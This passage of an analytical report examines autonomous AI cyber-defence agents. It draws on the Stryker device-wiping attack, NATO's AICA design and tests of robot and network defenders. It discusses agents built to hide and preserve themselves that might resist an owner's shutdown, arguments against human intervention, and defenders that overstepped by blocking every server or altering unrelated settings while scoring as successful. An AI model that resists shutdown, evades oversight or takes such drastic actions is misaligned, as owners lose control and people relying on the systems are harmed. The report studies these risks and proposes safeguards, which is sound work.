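The two lower figures are compatible, because phones and other computers could easily make up the difference. Handala's figure is harder to believe. It would mean about 3.6 devices per employee, and Stryker's website lists operations in 61 countries, not 79. The group also had a reason to exaggerate. Even so, The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence* repeats its figure as fact. The best available estimate is about 80,000, though it depends on one anonymous source.

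Handala also claimed to have stolen 50 terabytes of data. Stryker said investigators had found no sign of this (McCann, 2026, *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices*).

### Almost three weeks without production

Stryker's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on the day of the attack, said the company did not know how long a full restoration would take. The next day Stryker confirmed disruption to orders, manufacturing and shipping. Its sales representatives took some orders by hand, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that Britain's National Health Service told hospitals about an interim ordering system. Hospitals postponed some operations planned for the week of 16 March because implants made for individual patients had not arrived.

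Stryker at first described the damage as confined to its Microsoft systems. A later *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed on 23 March, widened this to the corporate network, "including but not limited to the Microsoft environment."

Lobo told investors that Stryker could not make products for almost three weeks and that its factories were fully operational again in the week of 1 April. MedTech Dive reports that at the second-quarter results, Stryker was still paying for repairs to its computer systems, and Lobo expected the backlog to reach a "manageable level" only by the end of the third quarter.

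Stryker has not said what the wiping cost in total. First-quarter sales grew 2.6% to $6.0 billion, compared with growth of 10% to nearly 12% in every quarter of 2025. An analyst at RBC Capital Markets calculated that organic sales, which exclude acquisitions and currency changes, were about $317 million below analysts' expectations. A rough estimate based on the company's own forecast is similar. Organic growth was 2.4%, according to Stryker (2026), and the company had forecast 8% to 9.5% for the year. On the previous year's first-quarter sales of $5.9 billion, that gap is worth about $330 million to $420 million.

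Most of this was probably a delay and not a permanent loss. In April, Stryker kept its forecast for the year, and hospitals that wanted its beds were still waiting for them. But urgent surgery, such as for a broken hip, can't wait for a factory to restart. Lobo acknowledged losing some urgent cases, partly because some hospitals would not let Stryker's representatives in.

### The heart traces in Maryland

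Stryker has said throughout that the attack did not affect its medical products. According to the company, its Mako surgical robot has no network connection, its connected beds and defibrillators operate independently of the company's network, and several of its hospital communication services run on other companies' clouds. Investigators from Palo Alto Networks, working with Stryker, found no evidence that the attackers had reached customers' systems.

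Patients were affected anyway. Ambulance crews use Stryker's Lifenet service to send a patient's heart trace ahead to the hospital, so that staff can prepare to treat a heart attack. Cline writes in *From medicine to ambulances* that on 11 March paramedics across Maryland found the system was down. Stryker said the next day that Lifenet was working normally, but that some hospitals and software suppliers might have paused transmissions.

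Court documents help reconcile the two accounts. According to The Record, prosecutors wrote that the attack led some hospitals to temporarily suspend their connections to Stryker for fear that it would spread to them. Clinicians had to rely on radio and spoken descriptions, and prosecutors concluded that the attack had in some cases interfered with emergency care. Most likely, Lifenet kept running and the hospitals disconnected from it.

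If so, the harm in Maryland came from a quarantine. The hospitals' decision was understandable, because on the first morning nobody outside Stryker could tell how far the attackers had got. But the connections they cut carried information that patients needed, and the threat apparently never materialised. A defensive agent with authority to cut off a compromised supplier would probably have made the same choice within seconds, perhaps at every hospital that used it. A list of connections that the agent may not cut without asking a clinician would help if it included Lifenet.

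### A second administrator

Microsoft (2026) published advice on protecting Intune three days after the attack, and CISA urged organisations to follow it. Microsoft advised giving each administrator only the permissions the job requires, over only the devices it concerns. It also advised using phishing-resistant login methods and requiring a second administrator to approve high-impact changes such as wiping devices, running scripts or altering administrators' roles. *Best Practices* (2026) from Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share security information, recommends a second approver for all destructive Intune commands.

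With this setting on, a wipe command doesn't take effect until someone using a different account approves it. The rule covers commands sent by other software as well as those from the console, according to *3 Best Practices to Secure Microsoft Intune Administration*. Changing the rule also requires a second approval, as petervanderwoude.nl's *Preventing accidental device wipe with multiple administrative approval in Microsoft Intune* explains, so one administrator can't switch it off alone.

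CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* (2025) described the feature two days short of a year before the attack. It is unclear from public accounts whether Stryker had not turned it on for wipes or the attackers got past it.

Requiring a second administrator to approve wipes would very likely stop an intruder who has stolen one ordinary administrator's account. It would also catch honest mistakes, such as wiping the wrong person's laptop. It is weaker against an intruder with two accounts, and the attackers at Stryker reportedly created a new one with the highest privileges. If such an account can also choose the approvers, the second approval adds little protection. Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* makes the related criticism that CISA's measures are essential but mainly harden administrators' access and leave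 a broader architectural problem. Requiring approval for wipes also would not have stopped the intruders from reading or copying data.

An approver may also say yes out of habit, though a request to wipe the whole company's devices should stand out.

Waiting until morning for approval to wipe a lost laptop usually does little harm, but a defensive agent is meant to act faster than that. One way to keep both speed and human approval is to let the agent quarantine a device on its own but require a person's approval to wipe or reflash it. The quarantine contains the attack while the person decides. This works for most office computers, but if a machine is unsafe to quarantine, the person has to be available immediately.

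### From laptops to pumps and controllers

The Stryker attack shows the damage an intruder can do with permissions that an autonomous defensive agent would need. An agent that can wipe or reflash a fleet must hold credentials that every machine in it accepts. Whoever steals those credentials can send the commands directly, so making the agent more accurate would not help. No AI agent took part in the attack, and the devices that the attackers reportedly wiped were office equipment, so the case provides no evidence about how well an agent would judge an alarm.

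An agent's credentials may be even more attractive to attackers than an administrator's, because an agent stays logged in all the time and its owner expects it to act at night. A burst of commands at 3 a.m. looks odd coming from a person, who uses a powerful account only occasionally. But the owner can give an agent much narrower permissions than Stryker's attackers had, such as permission to quarantine machines on one ward but not to wipe any.

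Ginter, in *80K Stryker Devices Wiped Following Iran-Attributed Attack*, raises the same concern about industry, where an intruder in a cloud system could affect thousands of devices through their encrypted connections. Ginter writes for Waterfall, a company that sells protection for industrial networks and so benefits from the concern, but the reasoning is sound. At Stryker, the console that managed the company's laptops apparently could not send commands to its defibrillators or beds, and this separation probably protected patients better than any approval rule could have. A hospital would lose this separation if it put its laptops and infusion pumps under one agent.

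### What one command can cost

Owners can also limit the damage after an attacker gets the credentials. They can cap how many devices the system will wipe in an hour and hold each command for a set time so that someone can cancel it. They can also keep offline recovery images, which are copies of the devices' software stored where the management system cannot reach them.

Suppose an intruder orders a system to wipe 80,000 devices. The wiping takes three hours, and staff shut the system down three hours after the first device goes blank. A technician needs two hours to rebuild a device from scratch, or half an hour with a recovery image, and 400 technicians each work eight hours a day. These numbers are illustrative, except for the 80,000 devices and the three hours of wiping.

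| Safeguard | Devices wiped | Technician hours | Working days to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80,000 | 160,000 | 50 |
| Offline images only | 80,000 | 40,000 | 12.5 |
| Cap of 100 an hour | 300 | 600 | Less than 1 |
| Cap and offline images | 300 | 150 | Less than 1 |
| Six-hour delay, staff get an alert and cancel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six-hour delay, nobody looks | 80,000 | 160,000 | 50 |

The cap makes the biggest dependable difference. Unlike a cap on quarantine, a cap on wiping has almost no downside, because a company that normally wipes 22 devices a day will hardly ever need to wipe 100 in an hour. But the intruder must not be able to raise the cap. If the account that sends the wipe commands can also raise it, the first row of the table applies again.

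A delay can prevent all of the damage, but only if someone notices the pending wipes and cancels them in time. Every device works normally during the six hours, so nobody has a reason to check unless the system sends an alert. Intune's approval feature has a similar weakness, because it doesn't alert approvers to waiting requests, according to System Center Dudes, a site for Intune administrators. But a request that nobody notices stays blocked, while a delayed command goes ahead. Delays also give a laptop thief more time, so an owner could let the first few wipes of the day through immediately and delay only large batches.

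If the other safeguards fail, offline images can help staff restore wiped devices. The images must be usable without the management system, since staff may have had to shut it down or may no longer trust it. Forrester's *The Stryker Attack* argues that companies' resilience plans must cover these management tools. An image restores software but not the files someone saved on the device, so it would not have recovered the photographs on an employee's personal phone.

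Infusion pumps and other physical machines are harder to restore than laptops. A hospital would need an image for each model of pump, a separate copy of each pump's settings, and time to test the pump before connecting it to a patient. Technician hours also don't account for harm to patients, which matters most. Wiping 300 infusion pumps, unlike wiping 300 laptops, could kill someone before the first technician arrives. The cap on remote wipes would have to be far lower than 100 an hour for pumps, and it should be zero for pumps in use.

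## NATO's proposal for a defensive agent aboard vehicles

A NATO research group proposed the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA), which it worked on from 2016 to 2020. The agent would run inside a single vehicle, ship or drone and keep working when nobody could reach it. It would take destructive action only on its own computer, whereas one web console at Stryker could erase devices all over the world. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018) describe the design in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*. They hoped NATO countries would share it so that their agents could cooperate.

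The group assumed that an enemy's malicious software would usually get aboard, so the agent's job is to fight it there. A US government audit that Kott and colleagues cite lends this assumption some support. It found mission-critical weaknesses in nearly all the major weapons programmes tested between 2012 and 2017. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, Kott (2023) extends the idea to civilian machines such as self-driving cars and industrial robots.

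### Five functions aboard a drone

The group uses a drone to show what the agent has to protect: the main computers, the sensors, the communications equipment and the actuators, which move the physical parts. Suppose an enemy is jamming the radio of such a drone in flight, and malicious software that came aboard during maintenance starts changing the navigation settings. (This example is an illustration, but the five functions are the group's.)

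The agent first collects data from the drone's computers and internal network. It then compares the data with known patterns and concludes that an unauthorised program is changing the settings.

When planning, the agent predicts the effects of several possible responses, which might include deleting the program, quarantining it or restarting the navigation computer. A separate component then checks these plans against the agent's goals and constraints, removes steps that don't fit the situation and adds precautions. It could reject the restart because the drone would briefly have no navigation, choose quarantine, and add a step to save the current settings first.

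Negotiation means consulting other agents or a command post. The agent might ask another agent on the flight-control computer to ignore new navigation settings for a while. It can't consult the base while the radio is jammed, and if the malicious software can also read messages sent inside the drone, the agent may have to act without consulting anyone.

During execution, the agent carries out the steps in order. It checks whether each step finished and had the intended effect, and changes the plan if not. In the final stage, learning, it compares the outcome with its goals and updates its knowledge for the next attack.

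This is a sensible design, and checking the effects of an action goes further than the antivirus program that quarantined svchost.exe did. But Kott adds that when time is short, the agent may have to skip the reasoning and use simple rules of the form "if this happens, do that". Because the need to respond within seconds is one of the main arguments for having the agent, it would be least able to consider side effects in the emergencies that best justify its autonomy.

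The group also leaves detecting abnormal physical behaviour to the platform's other monitoring systems. An agent without a good connection to those systems could record a quarantine as successful while the drone was losing height.

### Permission to delete

The design requires the agent to delete or quarantine software and data on its own, within specified rules of engagement (military orders that set out when and how force is allowed). It must also weigh the risks and benefits of doing so. Kott and colleagues admit that the agent might "break" the computer it defends, disable important software or corrupt data. They argue that in a military setting, people have to balance this risk against the death or destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

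Under the earlier threshold rule, fairly weak evidence can justify a drastic response when an enemy is trying to kill the crew. A hospital can't simply adopt the military's answer, because most intruders in its network are probably after money or records.

The agent may also copy itself to another computer, but only within a friendly network and in exceptional, well-specified conditions. Kott and colleagues say these restrictions make it different from a "good virus" such as the worm that tried to remove Blaster. They are right that the restrictions solve the problem of consent. But copying weakens one of the design's best limits, which is that the agent may destroy software only on its own computer, because each copy adds another computer where it may do so.

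In the group's example, the vehicle is parked for maintenance when malicious software enters from the maintenance equipment and starts exploring the vehicle's systems. The agents detect it, warn each other and refuse unauthorised changes. They then isolate the vehicle's subsystems from one another and start diagnostics. Isolation is safe in this case because the vehicle is stationary. The group acknowledges that an attack could also come while the vehicle is moving, when the agents might have to carry on a mission with degraded systems. That case is harder, and this example provides little evidence of how well the agents would handle it.

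### The case for acting alone

Kott's argument for autonomy starts from the fact that there are too few security specialists to put one in every vehicle, and a drone or self-driving car may have nobody aboard. Specialists can work remotely, but sophisticated malware may cut or forge the vehicle's communications early in an attack. On a battlefield, the enemy may jam them, or the crew may need radio silence to avoid detection. If a criminal takes control of a car at high speed, its passengers may need a response within seconds, which no remote team can provide.

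This argument is convincing for a jammed drone but weaker for an infusion pump in a hospital, where a nurse may be close enough to disconnect the pump by hand. The nurse can't diagnose an intrusion but can still move the patient to another pump.

Tests in an isolated laboratory of industrial equipment, published in October 2026 by the American consulting company Booz Allen, strengthen the argument from speed. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, got from the edge of the network to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, and moved physical equipment within minutes. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) includes moving the equipment in the 16 minutes, while Townsend applies that figure only to reaching the control network.

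Human defenders can be much slower than automated attackers. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* describes an automated attacker that took over a whole domain, the system that manages an organisation's accounts and computers, in six minutes, while a traditional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval. The company also reported that intruders in 2025 took less than 30 minutes on average to be able to move beyond the first system they entered, and that the fastest took seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Booz Allen’s Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure*.

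The 45-minute figure comes from research for one of the AI security products that Booz Allen sells. Results from another security company, Frenos, are more mixed. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that Frenos asked ten AI models to plan attacks on industrial systems, in 2,520 attempts. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time, but three others that Frenos classed as frontier models succeeded only 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. The best model that anyone can download reached 36.2%. The two companies' results don't conflict, because Frenos tested planning, while Booz Allen's models had to carry out their attacks. But Frenos's results suggest that a perfect score in eight scenarios depends a lot on which models Booz Allen used. Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a better one would have raised the scores.

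Taken at face value, these times mean that an attacker who needs 16 minutes would finish almost half an hour before a 45-minute chain of approval. But 16 minutes is a long time for an operator who is already at the controls, has seen the alarm and has authority to cut a connection. The tests are therefore a strong reason to remove layers of approval and let software contain an intrusion immediately. They don't show that a person can never act in time, though people will probably have less time to act as the models improve.

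### Grabbing the wheel

Kott describes AICA as "essentially a robot that, by necessity, must be given a chain saw." Kott, who has worked on human supervision of such agents with colleagues Ligo and Linkov, argues that stepping in during operation may increase the harm, even though having a person ready to stop the agent's mistakes is the natural precaution.

The argument uses the example of a pedestrian suddenly appearing in front of a self-driving car. The passenger could seize the controls and swerve, or let the car carry out its own collision-avoidance routine. Kott says the choice depends on which of them is more likely to avoid the collision, and that this is probably the car. The passenger is out of practice from driving less since buying the car, and is probably not paying full attention, so should leave the controls alone.

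Kott thinks the human's chances are even worse in cyber defence than in driving. Engineers originally designed cars for people to drive, and many people drive well, but hardly anything in a computer network was designed for human senses. A supervisor can't follow what the agent is doing, let alone improve on it, because there is far too much information and events are over too quickly.

People should shape the agent before it has to act. Designers can set its goals, write its decision rules, choose its training data and constrain its actions, then test how it behaves in a set of cases. Once it is in service, supervisors can watch its behaviour over time and adjust its goals and constraints or give it new training examples, without switching it off. They should make these changes deliberately, not during a fight.

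A well-meaning supervisor could make things worse, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets 950 right. A hurried supervisor corrects 60% of the 50 mistakes but wrongly overrules 10% of the correct decisions. This fixes 30 mistakes and adds 95, so the total rises from 50 to 115.

Kott gives no measurements of how supervisors perform, so the argument rests on the analogy and on general facts about human attention. The argument still seems right about split-second decisions, but the proposed alternative also has weaknesses. Tests before deployment cover only the situations that somebody thought of. The design also requires the agent to keep learning in service, so by the time it acts in an emergency, it may no longer behave as it did when it passed the tests.

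Unfamiliar situations are a known weakness of current defensive agents. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army's cyber research institute at West Point report in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026) that agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) are good at quickly choosing a way to contain an attack but struggle with networks that differ from those they trained on. A defender has the advantage of knowing its own network, as long as nobody has changed it since the training.

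### Limits, vetoes and a separate switch

The car analogy covers only one kind of human control, grabbing the wheel. A passenger who shouldn't do that can still refuse to let the car set off in thick fog, or tell it to pull over at the next safe place, because neither requires faster reflexes than the car has.

Pre-authorised limits are compatible with Kott's view, since the proposal includes constraining the agent beforehand. It matters where the limit is placed, because an attacker who takes over the agent may be able to remove a rule in the agent's own software. A fault in the learning function, which draws on a component for modifying the agent's goals, might also remove it.

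NATO researchers had already proposed a sturdier safeguard, physically separating a system's lethal equipment from the part the agent controls so that even a rogue agent could not reach it. A person or conventional software would control the lethal equipment. The proposal appears in a section of *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), a report on the group's 2017 workshop in Prague. A hospital could apply the same separation to a pump by giving the agent access to its network connection but no electrical path to its motor.

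The workshop report also suggests running three versions of an agent and acting on a majority vote. As with multiple detectors, this would fail if the agents made the same mistakes, and agents trained on the same data may well do so.

A slow veto, in which a person has time to refuse an irreversible action, also survives the objection. Let e be the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that the supervisor catches, and f the share of correct decisions that the supervisor wrongly blocks. Write L_wrong for the harm from letting a wrong action through and L_block for the harm from blocking a right one. Allowing the veto reduces the expected harm when

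e × c × L_wrong > (1 − e) × f × L_block

With the numbers above, this becomes 0.03 × L_wrong > 0.095 × L_block, so the veto is worth having if a wrong action does more than about 3.2 times the harm of blocking a right one. In the car, swerving wrongly and failing to swerve are about equally bad, so the passenger should not intervene. A veto is easier to justify for deleting the only copy of a machine's control software, because a wrong deletion could put the machine out of use for days, while blocking a right one does little harm if the machine is safely quarantined. A supervisor with an hour to think should also catch more mistakes and block fewer correct decisions.

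The formula leaves out the harm caused by delaying every correct deletion. On a drone in flight, that harm may be unacceptable, because the agent cannot quarantine the flight computer and the malicious software keeps running until the deletion.

A stop outside the agent's control lets someone end the agent's involvement when it has plainly gone wrong or an attacker has captured it, as when it is disconnecting one healthy pump after another. A person can recognise that without understanding network traffic. But stopping the agent leaves the machine undefended, which gives an attacker a reason to trigger the stop. A stop command sent by radio is especially risky if the attacker can forge messages, and that possibility is one of Kott's reasons for putting the agent aboard. A physical switch avoids this risk, but only works where someone is able to reach it.

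The group's documents allow more human control than the car analogy suggests. Under the architecture, a human controller should be able to observe, direct and modify the agent's actions when circumstances permit. Kott accepts that in exceptional cases, safety may require the agent to contact a human, enter a fail-safe mode or even destroy itself. The workshop report envisages a human with final authority over decisions with lethal implications. Kott's objection is best read as applying to improvised intervention in a fast fight, and it does not justify building an agent that people cannot stop.

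### An agent that hides

Malicious software on the same computer will try to find and destroy the agent, so the group requires the agent to be stealthy, resist compromise and preserve itself. These precautions are sensible against an attacker, but they also make the agent harder for its owner to inspect and switch off.

The group requires the agent to report on itself when its controller asks, so that the controller can judge whether to trust it, and Kott says it must not deceive human operators. But a report can reveal the agent to any malicious software that is listening, so the agent has a reason not to report during an attack, when its owner most wants to know what it is doing. People other than the official controller may not know the agent is there, and a mechanic who finds a concealed program that resists removal would reasonably take it for an infection.

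Self-preservation is the more serious problem. The agent has to resist a shutdown order from an attacker but obey one from its owner, and the two may look identical, as the Stryker attack showed. An attacker with access to an authorised account could easily disable an agent that obeyed every command from it, but an agent that resisted suspicious commands might someday resist its owner.

Better software can't fully solve this problem, because a stolen credential is still valid. It makes more sense to put the final stop beyond the agent's control, for instance with a switch that cuts power to a separate processor that runs only the agent. The agent can then hide from other programs and defend itself against them without limits. Owners could also keep an identical copy of the agent on a test bench, where engineers can examine it without exposing the one in service.

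The design also lets a remote control node update the agent's software, so putting the agent aboard the vehicle reduces but does not eliminate the risk of a takeover like the one at Stryker.

### What the prototypes have done

Kott and colleagues said in their report that they knew of no agent with all these abilities. A later prototype, AICAproto21, used open-source components to combine several of the proposed agent's features. According to Kott, it responded to an indicated attack with a defensive action. This is a useful first step, but it doesn't establish that the agent can find an attack on its own or choose well among several responses.

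Britain has come closer to testing the idea on real machines. Its Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme was a four-year research project for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the defence ministry's research arm, and was due to end in March 2025. It aimed to develop military platforms that could defend and repair themselves. Frazer-Nash, an engineering consultancy, led the work on the agents, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was responsible for evaluating them. Separating the two roles is sensible because developers tend to judge their own work leniently.

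Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*, written a few months before the programme ended, reports that it had funded more than £20 million of research. The most relevant project put a "cyber first aid agent" on a Dstl drone system. Initial field trials showed "successful integration for cyber responses", and the team planned more tests for January 2025. This result means that the agent worked with the drone's systems, but it doesn't show how often the agent raised false alarms, whether it could stop a determined attacker or how its responses affected the drone's flight.

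Another team was working with Dstl to install a group of cooperating agents on a realistic stand-in for the system that manages machinery aboard Royal Navy ships. Frazer-Nash believed this was a world first for the automated defence of military industrial controls. Work on military vehicles was at an earlier stage. Agents had defended against attacks on navigation and on communication between vehicles, but only in simulation. The developers were just beginning to discuss moving them to a more detailed digital model.

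Moving an agent out of simulation is hard because the agent can learn to exploit simplifications that a real machine doesn't share. QinetiQ's team was therefore studying how agents trained in a simple simulation behave when moved to a more realistic virtual network. The programme had also arranged its first exercise pitting human attackers against one of the agents. The exercise could reveal adversarial triggering if the attackers try to provoke the agent as well as get past it.

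One smaller project tried to find and repair flaws in virtual machines remotely, with no physical equipment at stake. It managed the remote scanning but ran out of time before completing the full repair process. The scanning tool also missed several flaws that the researchers had planted. An agent relying on that tool would have left those flaws unpatched and might have reported the machines as safe.

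## An AI defender tested on a humanoid robot and a lawn mower

Like AICA, the Robot Immune System runs partly on the machine it protects, but it is a commercial product, made by Alias Robotics, the Spanish company where Mayoral-Vilches works. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports tests of it on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower. An attacking AI agent completed about three quarters of its objectives on the undefended robots and about a tenth when the defender was running. The paper mainly argues for changes to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. It covers the tests briefly and leaves out many details that an owner would want.

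### Two robots, with and without a defender

The humanoid was a Unitree G1, which has 43 degrees of freedom (separate ways its joints can move) and a cloud connection for remote operation and software updates, according to *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025). The mower, made by Hookii, finds its way around a garden with a camera, a laser scanner and GPS. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had found nine security flaws in it earlier in the year, which exposed at least 267 connected mowers. (*Certifying Ghosts* gives 38 flaws for the mower, but that is the total for the mower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot.)

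The Robot Immune System combines a conventional defence with an AI agent. The conventional part consists of tighter security settings (hardening), logs for investigators and a firewall that adjusts its rules. The AI agent runs continuously and chooses how to respond to an intrusion. Mayoral-Vilches tested each robot against the attacking agent, first without this protection and then with it.

| | Unitree G1 humanoid | Hookii mower |
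|---|---|---|
| Attack objectives completed, undefended | 79% | 75% |
| Attack objectives completed, defended | 14% | 8% |
| Time to flag the intrusion | Under 8 seconds | Under 12 seconds |
| State of the robot | Kept operating | Halted |

With the defence in place, the attacker never gained full control of either robot's computer or of any function that affects safety.

On the humanoid, the defender flagged an unusual connection, classified it as an attack and blocked it. It also replaced encryption keys that the whole fleet shared. On the mower, it closed an exposed connection, cut the channel that carried remote commands and restored the virtual boundary that keeps the mower in the garden. The mower also stopped.

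Stopping is a reasonable safe state for a mower. But Mayoral-Vilches writes that the machine keeps operating, while the results show that the defender stopped the mower. If stopping it had been one of the attacker's objectives, the defender would have achieved it. The humanoid has no simple safe state because it balances on two legs, and cutting power to its motors could make it fall on somebody.

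Replacing the keys is the riskiest of these actions because it affects robots that nobody is attacking. A robot that is switched off or out of range could miss the change and be unable to reconnect, so a false alarm on one humanoid could disconnect others in different buildings. An agent that can change every robot's keys also has the kind of fleet-wide control that the attackers used at Stryker.

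### Firewall, hardening or AI?

*Certifying Ghosts* does not give the number of objectives or runs. The smallest numbers that fit the percentages are 14 objectives for the humanoid, with completions falling from 11 to 2, and 12 for the mower, with completions falling from 9 to 1. Even with so few objectives, drops this large would be unlikely to happen by chance if the objectives were independent. But they probably aren't, because an attacker who can't get in can't complete the other objectives. Blocking one early step on each robot might therefore account for most of the improvement.

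A bigger problem is that the robots went from no protection to a firewall, hardening and an AI agent all at once. Closing an exposed connection in advance doesn't require AI. The company could easily do a third set of runs with the firewall and hardening but no agent, which would show how much the agent adds.

An experiment on a simulated military network, described in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the agent's contribution could be small. A defender using a small AI model put its blocking rules on its own computer instead of on the firewalls it was supposed to protect, and watched a different part of the network from the one under attack. The attacker still failed to take over any of the 15 machines. The researchers credit strong passwords and limits on login attempts, which were already in place. The attacker also had less than five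 hours, compared with about 48 hours in total when it took over the undefended network.

Alias Robotics built both the attacking agent and the defender, and it had already studied the robots' flaws. The defender might do much worse against a flaw the company had never seen. The company also has a financial interest in the result. The European Innovation Council lists an EU contribution of about €2.5 million to the company's €3.6 million project to develop the Robot Immune System. The results may still be right, but an independent team should repeat the tests with its own attacks.

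### Eight seconds with a human in the loop

The defender's times of 8 and 12 seconds are only rough indications, because Mayoral-Vilches calls its actions and timings "illustrative", even though they come from controlled evaluations. It is also unclear whether the figures are the time to flag the intrusion, as in the results table, or the time to contain it, as in the description of the timeline.

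Mayoral-Vilches adds that current defenders work with humans in the loop, at Levels 3 and 4 of the autonomy scale described earlier. *CAI Fluency* (2025) says a Level 3 system can carry out complete attack sequences in well-defined scenarios, while a Level 4 system aims to handle a whole security assessment with minimal human intervention. These definitions mostly concern finding flaws, so they don't specify which defensive actions need a person's approval. Hardly anyone could read an alert, understand it and approve a response within eight seconds, so if the timings are roughly right, the agent probably blocked the attack before any human review.

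### Ordinary use, bad moments and attacks on the defender

The tests did not measure false positives. Alias Robotics says the system learned normal traffic and detected anomalies in earlier trials on several kinds of robot, including the G1, but gives no false-positive figures. An owner connecting a new phone to the mower, or a technician connecting to the humanoid to repair it, might look much like an intruder.

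The company can measure false positives without an attacker. It would need about 3,000 hours of normal mowing without a false stop to show with 95% confidence that the defender wrongly stops a mower less than once in 1,000 hours. Ten mowers running ten hours a day would reach that total in a month. The owners should connect new phones, install updates and call in technicians during that month, because uneventful mowing would barely test the defender.

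The tests also don't show what happens if the defender acts at a dangerous moment. Humanoid robots are already entering limited trials in patient care, rehabilitation and hazardous workplaces, according to *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*. Blocking a command may be harmless while a humanoid is standing idle but could cause a fall while it is helping a patient out of bed. With nobody nearby, testers could trigger the defence while the robot walks, climbs or carries a weight, and record how it moves.

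Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that an AI defender gives attackers more places to try to get in, but leaves that problem to other research. Two incidents in the network experiments show that it is a practical concern. In one, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the attacking agent had read the defender's written instructions, which contained administrators' passwords. In the other, the defender changed passwords across a network but left the monitoring system poorly protected, and the attacker found a new password in that system's records of the defender's commands.

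The researchers dealt with the first problem by putting the two agents on separate computers. This is harder on a robot, because the defender's onboard software may share a computer with the intruder. A safer design would keep the fleet's keys off the robot and let the onboard agent act only on its own machine.

### Fixing a flaw without breaking the service

Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI defenders can keep up with AI attackers, based partly on *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (2025), a study by Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for security exercises. In each match, two teams received identical computers with security flaws. Each team had one AI agent to attack the other team's computer and one to defend its own, and all the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The defenders had an administrator's login, while the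 attackers had only the target's address. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and the platform deducted points if a computer's services stopped working.

| Measure of success | Teams (out of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and services stayed fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and no intruder got in | 7 | 15.2% |

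The second result, 54.3%, is the share of teams that patched at least one vulnerability. *Certifying Ghosts* describes it as the share of vulnerabilities patched, which is unknown because the platform does not provide a list of the vulnerabilities on each machine.

Defenders did better than attackers on the easiest measure, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02). When defenders also had to keep services fully available, they did slightly worse than attackers, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.81). The difference on the strictest measure was not significant either (p = 0.21).

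Mayoral-Vilches calls this an equilibrium, which is too strong. A lack of statistical significance in 46 deployments doesn't establish that the two sides are equal. On the strictest measure, the 95% confidence interval runs from a defender lead of about 4 percentage points to an attacker lead of about 30. The comparison also sets a low bar for attackers by counting any initial access as a success. Only one of the 46 attacking agents captured the flag that required full administrator access.

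In the matches, 14 of the 25 teams that fixed a flaw lost some availability. So did 7 of the 21 teams that fixed nothing, so bad patches can't explain all the service failures. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that defenders often changed settings unrelated to any flaw, such as those for remote login, and that people had to step in to redirect them. One more careful defender copied a script, removed a dangerous option from it and restarted the service, and its team kept a perfect availability score.

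Restarting a service like this would seldom matter on a website, because a visitor who gets an error can reload the page a few seconds later. But if the service controls the legs of a walking robot, even a one-second restart could make the robot fall. A check a few seconds later would show the service running, and the defender would get full marks even if the robot had fallen. As with the Jeep update, testers have to watch the machine move to catch this kind of failure.

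The delay a defender adds also matters. Mayoral-Vilches reports that the Robot Immune System inspects traffic in less than 100 microseconds. If a robot updates its movements 1,000 times a second, inspecting one message would take less than a tenth of each cycle. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the robot behaves when the defender blocks a message.

### A perfect score with every server unreachable

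A security score that ignores availability can be misleading, because a defender could earn a perfect score by switching off the robot it is supposed to protect. The network experiments showed a similar problem. On a simulated business network of 30 computers, the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags (hidden files that prove a break-in) when there was no defender. With a defender on every computer, or one defender controlling them all, it captured none. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues scored this as 100% success, but the defenders had achieved this by blocking so many connections that every server became unreachable.

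In another experiment, a defender tightened the login settings on its own computer and locked itself out after four hours. It could do nothing for the rest of the exercise, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. On a robot, a similar mistake could also lock out the owner, and someone might have to repair the robot by hand.

*Certifying Ghosts* cites these experiments as evidence that defenders cut attackers' success to between 0 and 55%. That range leaves out the weaker results. When a single defender protected only one of the 30 computers, the attacker still captured 18 to 21 flags, about as many as with no defender.

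A better score for robots would count blocked attacks and lost functions separately, and weight each lost function by the harm its loss could cause at that moment. The mower's 8% would then not be clearly better than the humanoid's 14%, because only the mower stopped working. This hardly matters for a mower, since a needless stop usually does no worse than leave the grass uncut.

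## The US programme for autonomous patching in hospitals

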